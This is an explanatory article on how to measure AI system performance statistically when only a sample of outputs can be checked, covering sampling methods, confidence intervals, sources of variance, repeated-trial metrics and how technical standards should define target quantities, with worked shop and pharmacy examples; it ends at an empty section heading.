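# Measuring AI performance when only some outputs can be checked: sampling, margins of error and pass marks in technical standards

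## Why a test score is an estimate

To find out how well an AI system performs, testers give it a set of inputs, decide which outputs are acceptable and work out the share that passed, which is the test score. Each input, whether a question, prompt or task, is a test item. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring method, which testers can use to compare systems. A technical standard is a written rule for doing such work the same way every time. The European Union's regulation on standardisation (2024) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated or continuous use and that nobody is compelled to follow. A standard for AI testing might fix where the items come from, how many there are, how to judge the outputs and the lowest passing score.

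The bodies now writing such rules include the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the European organisations whose standards support EU law. Buyers use test results to choose between products, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* mentions. Certifiers use them to decide whether a product conforms to a standard. The *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), a course text from ISTQB, an international board that certifies software testers, says that developers in regulated fields such as healthcare and transport often have to show with high confidence that a system meets a safety or fairness threshold.

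### Why nobody can check everything

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 choices for each token in a prompt. For prompts exactly 100 tokens long, roughly a short paragraph, that gives 100,000^100, or 10^500, possibilities. A computer that had checked a billion of these prompts every second since the universe began would have checked fewer than 10^27.

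Most of those prompts are gibberish, so the figure overstates the problem, but 10^100 prompts would remain even if only ten tokens made sense at each position. Real inputs are also often much longer than a paragraph. ISTQB's syllabus calls this the "input explosion problem" and adds other sources of variation: hidden instructions from the developer, earlier parts of the conversation, and settings that change how the model writes.

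Even testing a system once on every possible prompt would only give an estimate of its performance, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One acceptable answer shows that the system can answer a prompt acceptably, but not how often it will.

Some populations of inputs are small enough to list. For example, a shop could retrieve every request that customers sent to its AI assistant last year. But somebody would still have to judge each answer, and the list would not include next year's requests.

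### From 200 answers to a claim about two million

Suppose the shop's assistant received two million requests last year, and the shop wants to know what share of them the current version would answer correctly. These requests are the target population, meaning all the inputs the test is meant to support a claim about, and the unknown share is the target quantity. A tester picks 200 requests by lottery, so that each of the two million has the same chance of selection. This is random sampling, and the 200 requests are the sample. The assistant answers 180 of them correctly, so it scores 90%.

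Another random draw of 200 requests might have given a score of 88% or 93%. Statisticians call this scatter between repeated samples variance. If the true share is 90%, scores from samples of 200 have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 2.1 percentage points. Bias is an error in the same direction every time. A tester who picked only short requests, because they are quicker to judge, would probably get a score that was too high each time.

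ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) uses "sample" to mean a single piece of data, and "bias" to mean a systematic difference in the treatment of people, groups or objects. Both words have different meanings in statistics, so a document that uses terms from both fields has to make clear which meaning applies.

A confidence interval turns the scatter into a range around the score. For 180 correct answers out of 200, one common method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. The 95% is the method's success rate. If a hundred testers each drew their own 200 requests and calculated an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true share. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* likewise defines the success rate as a property of the procedure, since any single interval either contains the true value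 or misses it.

To conclude from the interval that there is a 95% chance that the true share lies between 85% and 93%, the tester would need a further assumption about which shares were plausible before the test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this reading of an interval among the common errors. The error is easy to make. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* first describes a range that is "likely to contain" the true value, and only then explains the interval in terms of repeated samples. The chance that the next score will fall inside the interval is also below 95%. Greenland and colleagues calculate that it is about 83% for a second study of the same precision, under ideal conditions.

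A true share anywhere from about 85% to 93% is reasonably compatible with the shop's result, provided that the 200 answers were drawn at random and marked correctly. The calculation cannot show whether either condition was met.

### Four sources of doubt

A test score is uncertain partly because the tester could have chosen different questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The random choice of questions alone gives each total a standard deviation of about five, so the gap of two means little, even if each model would give the same answers if tested again. This uncertainty disappears only if no other questions matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose full list of questions is public.

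Scores also vary from run to run. A trial is one run of the system on one item, and two trials on the same item can end differently. Testers often try to prevent this by setting the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token, to zero, but this does not reliably work. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of AI agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail across two sets of runs that used the same model at temperature zero under identical conditions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks ten times each. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and temperature zero did not remove the spread. They trace the remaining randomness to computing details such as rounding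 and the way servers process requests in batches. A small difference early in a long task can then lead the agent to take different steps later.

Other systems' scores vary much less. For *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, almost 90% of benchmark results varied by less than one point over three runs, and the most variable benchmarks tended to be small. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), where agents operate a computer, a model called Astra had the same outcome every time on 48 of 50 tasks, earning full credit either in all five runs or in none. How much scores vary evidently depends on the system and the task, so a tester has to measure it.

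A tester who runs each request only once cannot tell how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of requests and how much from variation between runs. Suppose one assistant has a 90% chance of success on every request, and another always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the rest. Both will score around 90% on 200 random requests, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If the tester runs each request ten times and averages the results, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points for the first assistant but stays at 2.1 for the second, whose result on a given request never changes. The ordinary interval of 85% to 93% accounts for both sources of uncertainty, so the tester can use it without separating them.

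Graders, the people, programs or language models that decide whether an output is acceptable, also make mistakes. Some mistakes are random and partly cancel out, but others follow a pattern. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026), one small language model rejected 5% of correct answers written in the kind of English a second-language speaker might use, although it accepted the same answers in Standard English. Two other small models rejected none. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of all correct answers and never passes a wrong one, an assistant that answers correctly 90% of the time will score 85.5% on average.

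Finally, the test may not match how the assistant is used in practice. Customers may ask about a product that did not exist when the tester drew the sample of requests, or write in a language the sample left out. The assistant may also change. ISTQB's syllabus advises testers to treat an updated model as a new system that needs a new round of tests. NIST launched its ARIA evaluation programme partly to address gaps that make it hard to generalise from tests to the real world (NIST, 2024).

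### What a larger sample can and cannot fix

The usual response to an uncertain score is to test more items. Whether that helps depends on where the doubt comes from.

| Source of doubt | More items from the same source | More trials per item | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which items were chosen | Reduces it, if the draw is random | No effect | Drawing set numbers from each kind of request |
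| Run-to-run variation | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reporting how often results change |
| Grader mistakes | Reduces haphazard slips; leaves consistent ones | The same | Checking the grader against known answers; using several graders |
| Differences between test and use | No effect | No effect | Newer or more realistic items; checks after release |

A short formula makes the first three rows more exact. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of a score into parts and divides each part by the number of things the tester has averaged over. With most of the terms left out, it looks like this:

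variance of the score ≈ A/N + B/(N × R) + C/M

N is the number of items, R the number of trials per item and M the number of graders. A is how much the items differ in difficulty, B is how much results vary on the same item, and C is how much graders differ in strictness. C is not divided by N, so adding items does not reduce the error from graders' strictness. Suppose the shop uses one grader, and graders' strictness has a standard deviation of 3 points. With 200 requests, the combined standard deviation is about 3.7 points. With 20,000 requests it is still 3.0, although leaving the grader out of the calculation would give 0.2.

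Messing found this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Language models graded the same comparisons, using several versions of the grading instructions. Messing calculated 95% intervals from a single grader with a single version of the instructions, and checked whether they contained the average over three graders and five versions. With 100 comparisons, the intervals performed reasonably well. With 2,000, only 78% contained that average, because they had narrowed around one grader's opinion. Since the target was itself an average of grader scores, the experiment measures disagreement among graders. It cannot show which grader was right or reveal an error that all three shared.

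The formula does not account for differences between test and use. Messing gives the example of a test for toxic language that leaves out coded hate speech, so its result will be precise but incomplete. Similarly, if the shop tested 20,000 requests and the assistant answered 18,000 correctly, the interval would run from about 89.6% to 90.4%. But if all the requests came from customers writing in English, the large sample would not make the result any more informative about customers who write in Polish.

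### Software tests and factory inspection

Testers of conventional software also check only a small fraction of the possible inputs. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) includes among its principles that exhaustive testing is impossible except in trivial cases, and that tests can show the presence of defects but never prove their absence. A few tests can still reveal a lot when software follows explicit rules. If a program adds postage to orders under £50, a tester can try £49.99 and £50 and learn a good deal about every other amount, and a test that passes today will normally pass tomorrow. A language model has no written rule of that kind to connect one input with the next, so testing it is closer to factory inspection, where an inspector measures a random sample of bolts from a production lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot according to the number of defects. AI testers can likewise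 select cases at random and fix the pass rule and the acceptable risk of a wrong decision in advance. But the inspector's lot is finite and already made, and a good gauge gives nearly the same reading twice, whereas a shop's language model will receive customer requests that nobody has seen yet and may answer the same request differently each time.

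## Stating what the score is meant to measure

The shop wanted to know what share of two million requests its assistant would answer correctly. That description is too loose for a standard. Two careful testers could get different results if one of them counts "I don't know" as correct, or runs each request five times and keeps the best attempt. A target quantity should be specific enough that someone with unlimited time and money could work it out exactly without asking its author any questions.

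### What to write down

For the shop, a usable definition might look like this:

| Element | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| System | The shop's assistant | The model version, hidden instructions, tools, temperature and spending limit released on 1 March |
| Target population | Customer requests | All requests received last year, in any language, including repeats |
| Conditions of use | Normal use | First message of a new conversation, with access to the customer's order record |
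| Event counted | A good answer | An answer that agrees with the shop's written policy and the order record; refusals and timeouts are failures |
| Unit of trial | A test | One answer to one request |
| How trials combine | The average | The mean of three trials for each request, then the mean over all requests |

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps using software tools. Its performance depends on both the model and the scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control logic around the model, so the model's name is not enough to identify the system. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, therefore treats the whole configuration as the system being tested, including the agent's stopping rule and budget. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the information given to the agent affected the result more than the choice of model did in all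 four tasks.

Changing how results are combined can change the score even if the system stays the same. Suppose 80% of the shop's requests are about deliveries, of which the assistant gets 95% right, and 20% are about refunds, of which it gets 70% right. Its score is 90% if every request has equal weight and 82.5% if the two topics have equal weight. The 90% figure suits a claim about the typical request. The 82.5% figure may suit a shop that cares as much about refunds as deliveries, but it describes a mix of requests that the shop does not receive. If the sample contains no refund requests, neither figure can be calculated without guessing how well the assistant handles them.

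The event also includes who or what decides that an answer is correct. Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first on AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent runs, when experts labelled the runs, but GPT-4o ranked first when a small language model labelled them. There must also be a rule for counting unfinished runs. If the shop's assistant answers 170 requests correctly, gets 20 wrong and times out on 10, it scores 85% with the timeouts counted as failures and 89.5% with them left out. The rule can matter a great deal for agents. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents in business software, counts system errors as failures, which makes sense if the claim is about whether the customer's job gets done.

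The unit being scored could be a message, a conversation or a customer. If an assistant gets 95% of messages right and its mistakes are independent, only about 60% of its ten-message conversations will be free of mistakes. Both figures are accurate, but a supplier would probably prefer to advertise the higher one.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Testers can use a benchmark score to make a claim about the items in the benchmark or about items like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of items from which the benchmark's items are assumed to be drawn.

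Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy often have the same best estimate, but their margins of error differ. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the system might give different answers if it ran again. Generalized accuracy is uncertain for that reason and because the benchmark could have contained other items. A buyer checking a supplier's published result on a named benchmark needs benchmark accuracy. The shop needs generalized accuracy because it wants to know about requests outside the sample.

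Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In an invented example, two models take a 200-item test, and each gives the same answers on every run. Both get the same 150 items right, the first alone gets another 14 right, and the second alone gets another 6. The first model is four percentage points better on this benchmark, with no uncertainty. But the gap comes from the 20 items that only one model got right, and these could easily have split differently in another draw of items. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in generalized accuracy runs from just below zero to about eight points, so the test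 does not show that the first model is better on items of this kind.

A claim about generalized accuracy also needs a population to generalize to. Benchmark authors rarely draw their items at random from a list. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, used the most recent free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and acknowledge that treating them as a random sample is an idealisation. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, limits its claim to a locked set of tasks and calls the score a census, with no sampling error. It makes no claim about business tasks in general or about variation between runs. Each system runs only once, and a second run on the same tasks could produce a different score.

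### The variance of each measure

Suppose a tester draws N items at random and runs each one R times. The system has some probability p of success on each item, which may be 1 for an easy item and 0.3 for a hard one. The result of a single run on an item has a variance of p(1 − p), which is zero if the system always succeeds or always fails and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5.

Averaging R independent trials on an item divides this variance by R. Averaging over N items divides it by N again. If B is the average of p(1 − p) over the items, this gives the variance of a score as an estimate of benchmark accuracy:

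variance for benchmark accuracy = B/(N × R)

For generalized accuracy, the draw of items adds a second term. If A is the variance of p from item to item, the average p of N randomly drawn items has a variance of A/N, and the two terms add up:

variance for generalized accuracy = A/N + B/(N × R)

These are the first two terms of Messing's formula in the previous section, without the one for graders. (Both formulas assume that the items are unrelated. Groups of similar items carry less information, which matters for calculating the margin of error.)

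A and B add up to P(1 − P), the variance of a single yes-or-no result when the overall success rate is P. With one trial per item, the variance for generalized accuracy is therefore P(1 − P)/N, however it splits between items and runs. This is why the ordinary interval works for the shop's 200 requests. For benchmark accuracy, the same interval is too wide because it includes variation between items, which the claim does not cover.

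### Two systems that both score 80%

Two hypothetical systems resemble the pair of assistants in the previous section, but each scores 80% on 200 items. The first always gets the same 160 right, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every item. The standard error in the table is the standard deviation the score would have over repeated tests.

| | Always the same 160 right | 80% chance on every item |
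|---|---|---|
| A, variation between items | 0.16 | 0 |
| B, variation between runs | 0 | 0.16 |
| Standard error of benchmark accuracy, one trial per item | 0 | 2.8 points |
| The same, ten trials per item | 0 | 0.9 points |
| Standard error of generalized accuracy, one trial per item | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| The same, ten trials per item | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Success on at least one of five tries | 80% | 99.97% |
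| Success on all five tries | 80% | 33% |

A tester interested in generalized accuracy should average the ten trials for each item first, and then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. Putting all 2,000 results into the usual formula treats them as if they came from separate items, and gives a standard error of 0.9 points for both systems. For the first system, whose score on these 200 items never changes, this is too small by a factor of three if the claim is about new items, and too large if the claim is about these 200.

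Zhou and colleagues measured the size of this mistake by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Pooling all the runs gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed 99. The models behaved more like the first system than the second. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the interval for generalized accuracy by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the one that varied most. These figures come from one benchmark at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. Extra runs would probably help more at a higher temperature or with more problems of middling difficulty.

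### What a mixed model adds

A tester can estimate A and B directly from repeated trials, as Zhou and colleagues did, or fit a mixed model to the results. A mixed model is a regression with two kinds of effect. Fixed effects belong to things the tester has chosen and wants to know about, such as the AI systems under test. Random effects belong to things that stand in for a wider population, such as the items. Because each result is either right or wrong, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model, which works with the probability of success. In its simplest form:

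log-odds of success = ability of the system + easiness of the item

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. The model assumes that the items' easiness follows a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's width from the data. A system with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance of success on an average item. That chance falls to 60% if an item's easiness is −1 and rises to 92% if it is +1. Generalized accuracy is the average chance over the whole curve. With a standard deviation of 1, that average is about 76%, because hard items lower the chance more than easy items raise it.

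The model can use results from all the tested systems to estimate how hard each item is. In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, this approach gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. That precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that each item is equally hard for every system on the log-odds scale, and that item difficulties follow a bell curve, with no cluster of near-impossible items. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data, but such checks cannot show that the items represent the shop's customers.

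The estimated difficulties can also expose problems in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty for the 22 models. NIST suggests that people and language models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels may be wrong.

Splitting the variance shows differences that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other of questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each individual question but differed more from one question to the next, which is closer to the system that always gets the same 160 right. Someone trying to improve the results could look for the kinds of table question that the models get wrong. On the logic task, running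 each question several times and taking the majority answer might help.

A mixed model cannot estimate variance precisely from a handful of examples. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models that rate written responses, splits the variance in a simulated dataset with four prompts and three models. The estimated variance in severity between models was 0.08, with an interval from 0.02 to 4.1, because three models provide very little information about how models in general vary. A tester who tried three wordings of a request would have the same problem generalizing to every wording that customers might use.

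### Measures for repeated tries

The usual way to combine trials is to take the mean success rate. This suits claims about totals, such as how many of next month's requests the assistant will get right, but other kinds of claims need different measures.

| Measure | Claim it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | How often the system succeeds overall | The share of customer requests answered correctly |
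| Success in at least one of k tries | What a user can get by retrying, if something reliable picks out the good result | Code that a set of automatic tests can check |
| Success in all k tries | Whether people can depend on the same result every time | Refund requests that the assistant settles without human review |
| Worst case | Whether performance stays above a floor, or harm below a ceiling | The lowest score among the languages the shop serves |

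Programmers often use the second measure, known as pass@k. *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer-service test, introduced the third, pass^k, for work that needs consistency. On the related tau2-bench, Huang found that counting success in any of four attempts raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over a single attempt, but a customer who receives the wrong refund cannot usually choose the best of four attempts. For harmful behaviour, the relevant risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries, because someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep asking and needs to succeed only once.

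Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the first three measures for a coding agent, DeepSWE-preview. It solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per try, 52.9% in at least one of five tries and 15.5% in all five. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved about 88% at least once and only 0.5% every time. Instead, it solved some tasks dependably and others hardly at all, so its mean score was not enough to calculate the 15.5%.

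The order of the calculation therefore matters. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) specifies that testers should calculate these measures for each task first and then average over tasks. For an item with c successes in R trials, the standard estimate of success in all k tries is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes:

estimate for one item = (ways to choose k from c) / (ways to choose k from R)

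If a system succeeds in eight of ten trials, the standard estimate of its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 22%, because 56 of the 252 ways to choose five trials contain only successes. A shortcut, raising the observed success rate to the fifth power, gives 33%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that the shortcut's estimate is too high on average. The shortcut also understates the chance of at least one success. The error can be large when trials are few. If the true chance of success on an item is 80%, the chance of five successes in a row is 33%, but the shortcut gives 48% on average with five trials and about 37% with twenty. *One Success Isn't Reliability* nevertheless uses the shortcut, with 20 trials for each of 507 tasks, because the standard estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, where k is the number required in a row. Those zeros are a drawback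 for ranking individual tasks, but they keep the average over all tasks correct.

Worst-case measures need the most careful wording. The lowest score in a set of runs tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so the definition has to fix that number. The lowest score among several groups is also biased downward. If the assistant is 90% accurate in each of five languages and the shop tests 200 requests in each, the lowest of the five scores will be about 87.5% on average. A standard can set a minimum score for each group it names, but sampling cannot establish the worst answer a system would ever give, so it cannot confirm that the system "never gives dangerous advice".

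### Counting prompts or counting responses

An older disclosure shows what happens when the unit of trial is unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, released with the model in 2023, describes a test with 328 harmful prompts. In four cases, the model's response was scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* repeated both figures. But Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the model had answered each prompt five times, so the scoring covered 1,640 responses.

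Four flagged prompts out of 328 is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing four by the 1,640 scored responses would give 0.24%, but this isn't a meaningful rate because it mixes prompts with responses. If a flag meant that at least one of a prompt's five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The model card does not give the exact number, but it reports that about half the responses to one flagged prompt went wrong, which rules out both 4 and 20.

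The rate per prompt also depends on how many times the tester runs each prompt. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one harmful response is 41% in five tries and 65% in ten. Readers can compare "four of 328 prompts" with another model's result only if the report adds "in five responses each". Users receive single responses, and Kaur notes that the published figures do not show how often a single response is harmful.

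When an expert attacks a system by hand, sending a hundred messages that are each adapted to the previous reply, Kaur counts this as one trial. A second independent trial would have to start again with a different person or a different random starting point.

### Whether to require repeated runs

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that tests should routinely be repeated. They ran agents five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which they calculated by averaging their scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Smaller models were often at least as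 consistent as larger ones.

The study's measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if every task always ends the same way and 0 if every task succeeds in half its runs. The system that always gets the same 160 items right would score 1, and the one with an 80% chance on every item would score 0.36. But with only five runs per task, the second system would score 0.49 on average, because five runs often agree by luck, so scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and newer systems may be more consistent, as the Astra agent mentioned earlier was.

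In March 2026 the same group wrote to NIST about its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. The letter, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), drew on 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The group objected that the draft treated the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and wanted repeated runs to be "a fundamental protocol requirement rather than an optional parameter". They argued that two systems with equal accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time, and that an operator can plan around failures only if they are consistent in this way.

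The objection to repeated runs is that they use money that could pay for more items. Suppose a tester can afford 1,000 runs and has plenty of items. For the system that always gets the same items right, running 1,000 items once each gives a standard error of 1.3 points for generalized accuracy, whereas running 200 items five times each gives 2.8 points. For the system with an 80% chance on every item, both plans give 1.3 points. If new items cost nothing, spreading the runs over more items never makes the estimate of generalized accuracy less precise.

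New items do cost something, since somebody has to write them and check the answers. Zhou and colleagues give the number of trials per item that yields the smallest variance for a fixed budget:

best R = √((B × cost of an item) / (A × cost of a run))

With the values of A and B from their programming problems, running an item more than once becomes worthwhile when an item costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per item are ideal only when the item costs about 88 times as much. For long agent tasks, where a single run may be expensive, the ratio of item cost to run cost could be much lower. They recommend running a pilot with two or three runs per item, mainly to measure A and B, and spending the rest of the budget on new items.

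The two sides are largely trying to measure different quantities. The Princeton group wants to know whether an agent behaves the same way each time, which a single run can't show, while Zhou and colleagues want the most precise average. A standard can settle this by tying the number of runs to the claim. A claim of success in all five tries needs at least five trials per item, and a proper interval for benchmark accuracy needs at least two. For a claim about mean success on new requests, one trial per item is enough, and the shop would usually do better to add requests than repeat them.

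## Choosing the test inputs

Extra requests improve an estimate only if they come from the population that the claim is about. Take an online pharmacy whose assistant received a million messages last year. Before testing it, somebody has to make five decisions:

| Step | The pharmacy's decision |
|---|---|
| Define the target population | Every message that customers sent last year |
| Build a sampling frame | The server log, without staff test messages |
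| Choose a sampling method | A separate random draw from each of three types of message |
| Fix the sample size | 3,000 messages |
| Record what the frame leaves out | The 3% of messages that included a photo, which the log did not keep |

A sampling frame is the list or generator from which the tester draws items. A generator might be a program that fills names and numbers into a template question. The population is then whatever the program can produce, so if it never makes spelling mistakes, the results do not cover misspelled questions. Lists need to be cleaned before sampling. For example, if a log of customer messages stores a message again whenever the customer's connection drops, that message has more than one chance of being selected.

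The sample size depends on the margin of error that the tester can accept. For a simple random sample and 95% confidence, the usual planning formula is:

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / margin)²

With an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 246 items. Tests for rare failures need far more. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends a power analysis where possible, to calculate how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Testers should settle the number before the first run, because if they keep adding items until the score looks good enough, they will sometimes stop when it is high only by chance.

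The same guidance asks evaluators to acknowledge what they have excluded, and it is also useful to record how much is missing. Suppose the assistant fails on 1.1% of the messages in the log. Its failure rate for the whole year would be 1.07% if it handled all the missing photo messages correctly, and 4.07% if it failed on all of them.

### Ways to draw the items

| Method | How it works | Claim it supports |
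|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every item has the same chance of selection | A rate for the population |
| Stratified | The tester draws a set number at random from each group | A rate for each group, and for the population after weighting |
| Clustered | The tester draws whole groups at random, such as customers, and tests their messages | A rate for the population, usually with a wider margin |
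| Importance | Items that look likely to fail have a higher, known chance of selection | A rate for the population after weighting |
| Real traffic | The tester takes messages from actual use | A rate for that traffic, if the draw is random |
| Hand-picked difficult cases | An expert chooses or writes items | The existence of particular faults |

A sample can support a claim about a population only if every item in the population had some chance of being selected and the tester knows how those chances compare. The tester can then weight the results to correct for unequal chances.

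Clustered sampling is convenient when each customer's account takes time to set up, but similar messages from one customer carry less information than messages from different customers. If the tester draws customers at random and takes one message from each, a customer who wrote once counts as much as one who wrote 50 times. The result therefore describes the average customer, and the tester has to weight each customer's result by the number of messages they sent to describe the average message.

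A tester who uses real traffic still has to decide how to sample it. The first 500 messages on a Tuesday morning leave out everyone who writes at night. Messages that customers rated probably include too many from annoyed customers.

Hand-picked cases can find faults that random sampling would miss. If a pharmacist writes 50 tricky questions and the assistant fails on 15, the pharmacy has 15 answers to investigate. But the 30% failure rate is not an estimate of how often customers get bad answers, because nobody knows how often they ask such questions. Fifty correct answers would not show that the assistant rarely fails in ordinary use, either. A standard can require both hand-picked and random tests, as long as it keeps their results separate.

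### Three types of message

Suppose 90% of the pharmacy's messages are about orders, 9% are about prescriptions and 1% ask whether it is safe to combine two medicines. The assistant fails on 0.5%, 5% and 20% of them respectively. The overall failure rate is an average in which each group counts according to its share of use:

overall rate = sum of (group's share of use × group's failure rate)

= (0.90 × 0.5%) + (0.09 × 5%) + (0.01 × 20%) = 1.1%

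A tester who draws 1,000 messages of each type should expect about 5, 50 and 200 failures. Dividing the total of 255 by 3,000 gives 8.5%, almost eight times the true rate, because it weights every type equally. The sample itself is sound, since applying the weighted formula to the same 3,000 results gives 1.1%.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) includes a proof that the weighted estimate is unbiased for any way of dividing a fixed pool into groups, as long as the tester draws at least one random item from each. If the software that sorts messages by type makes mistakes, the estimate therefore loses precision but stays correct on average, provided that the weights are the shares the software itself assigned. (Calculating a margin of error takes at least two items per group.)

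The division of the 3,000 messages affects the precision of the result. The last two columns give standard errors in percentage points.

| Plan | Orders / prescriptions / combinations | Overall failure rate | Rate for combinations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 2,700 / 270 / 30 | 0.19 | 7.3 |
| Best for the overall rate | 2,186 / 676 / 138 | 0.16 | 3.4 |
| Equal groups | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.21 | 1.3 |

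The second plan uses Neyman allocation, which gives each group items in proportion to its share of use multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, √(p(1 − p)). Questions about combinations get more than four times their natural share because their results vary more than the results for questions about orders.

Oversampling the rare group is right if the pharmacy needs a separate figure for it, which seems likely when a wrong answer could injure someone. With 30 questions, the true rate of 20% is hard to tell from 10% or 30%. Equal groups solve that problem and raise the standard error of the overall rate only from 0.19 to 0.21 points. Moderate oversampling, as in the second plan, improves the overall estimate as well. With or without oversampling, the tester needs to know what share of messages each group makes up. If combination questions were really 2% of messages and orders 89%,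 the overall rate would be 1.3%, and adding test items would not reveal the mistake in the shares.

Neyman allocation also requires a guess at each group's failure rate. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, first runs 5% of the items in each group as a pilot and then distributes the rest of the budget. Pilots work less well when failures are rare. If the pharmacy tried 100 messages about orders, it would have a 61% chance of seeing no failures. A tester who relied on a pilot with no failures would estimate the variation as zero and allocate no more items to the group that accounts for 90% of use. Setting a minimum number of items per group avoids this.

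### Looking where failures are likely

Importance sampling extends the same idea to single items. The tester draws suspicious items more often than they occur in use, and then reduces the weight of each result to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of (result × P/Q)

The result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. P is the item's probability in normal use and Q is its probability in the test. If a tester drew the pharmacy's three types equally often, the weights would be 2.7 for orders, 0.27 for prescriptions and 0.03 for combinations, so one failed order question would count as much as 90 failed combination questions.

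*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to school mathematics problems in which a program varies the names and numbers. Failures were concentrated on certain values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The method is to draw some problems, find which ones the model fails, make the values in those problems more likely to be drawn, and repeat. For the same precision, it needed up to 156 times fewer runs than ordinary random sampling, although in another case it needed 3.7 times fewer.

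The estimate is unbiased only if Q is above zero for every item that could fail. Kim and colleagues therefore mix the original distribution into the new one. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed ten, which also prevents one unexpected failure from dominating the result. They tested small models and left out combinations of model and problem where they saw too few failures, so it is still unknown how much the method helps with the rarest failures. They also knew P exactly, because they had written the generator. The pharmacy could know P exactly too if it treated its log as the population, because each message would then have a probability of one in a million.

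### Covering combinations of conditions

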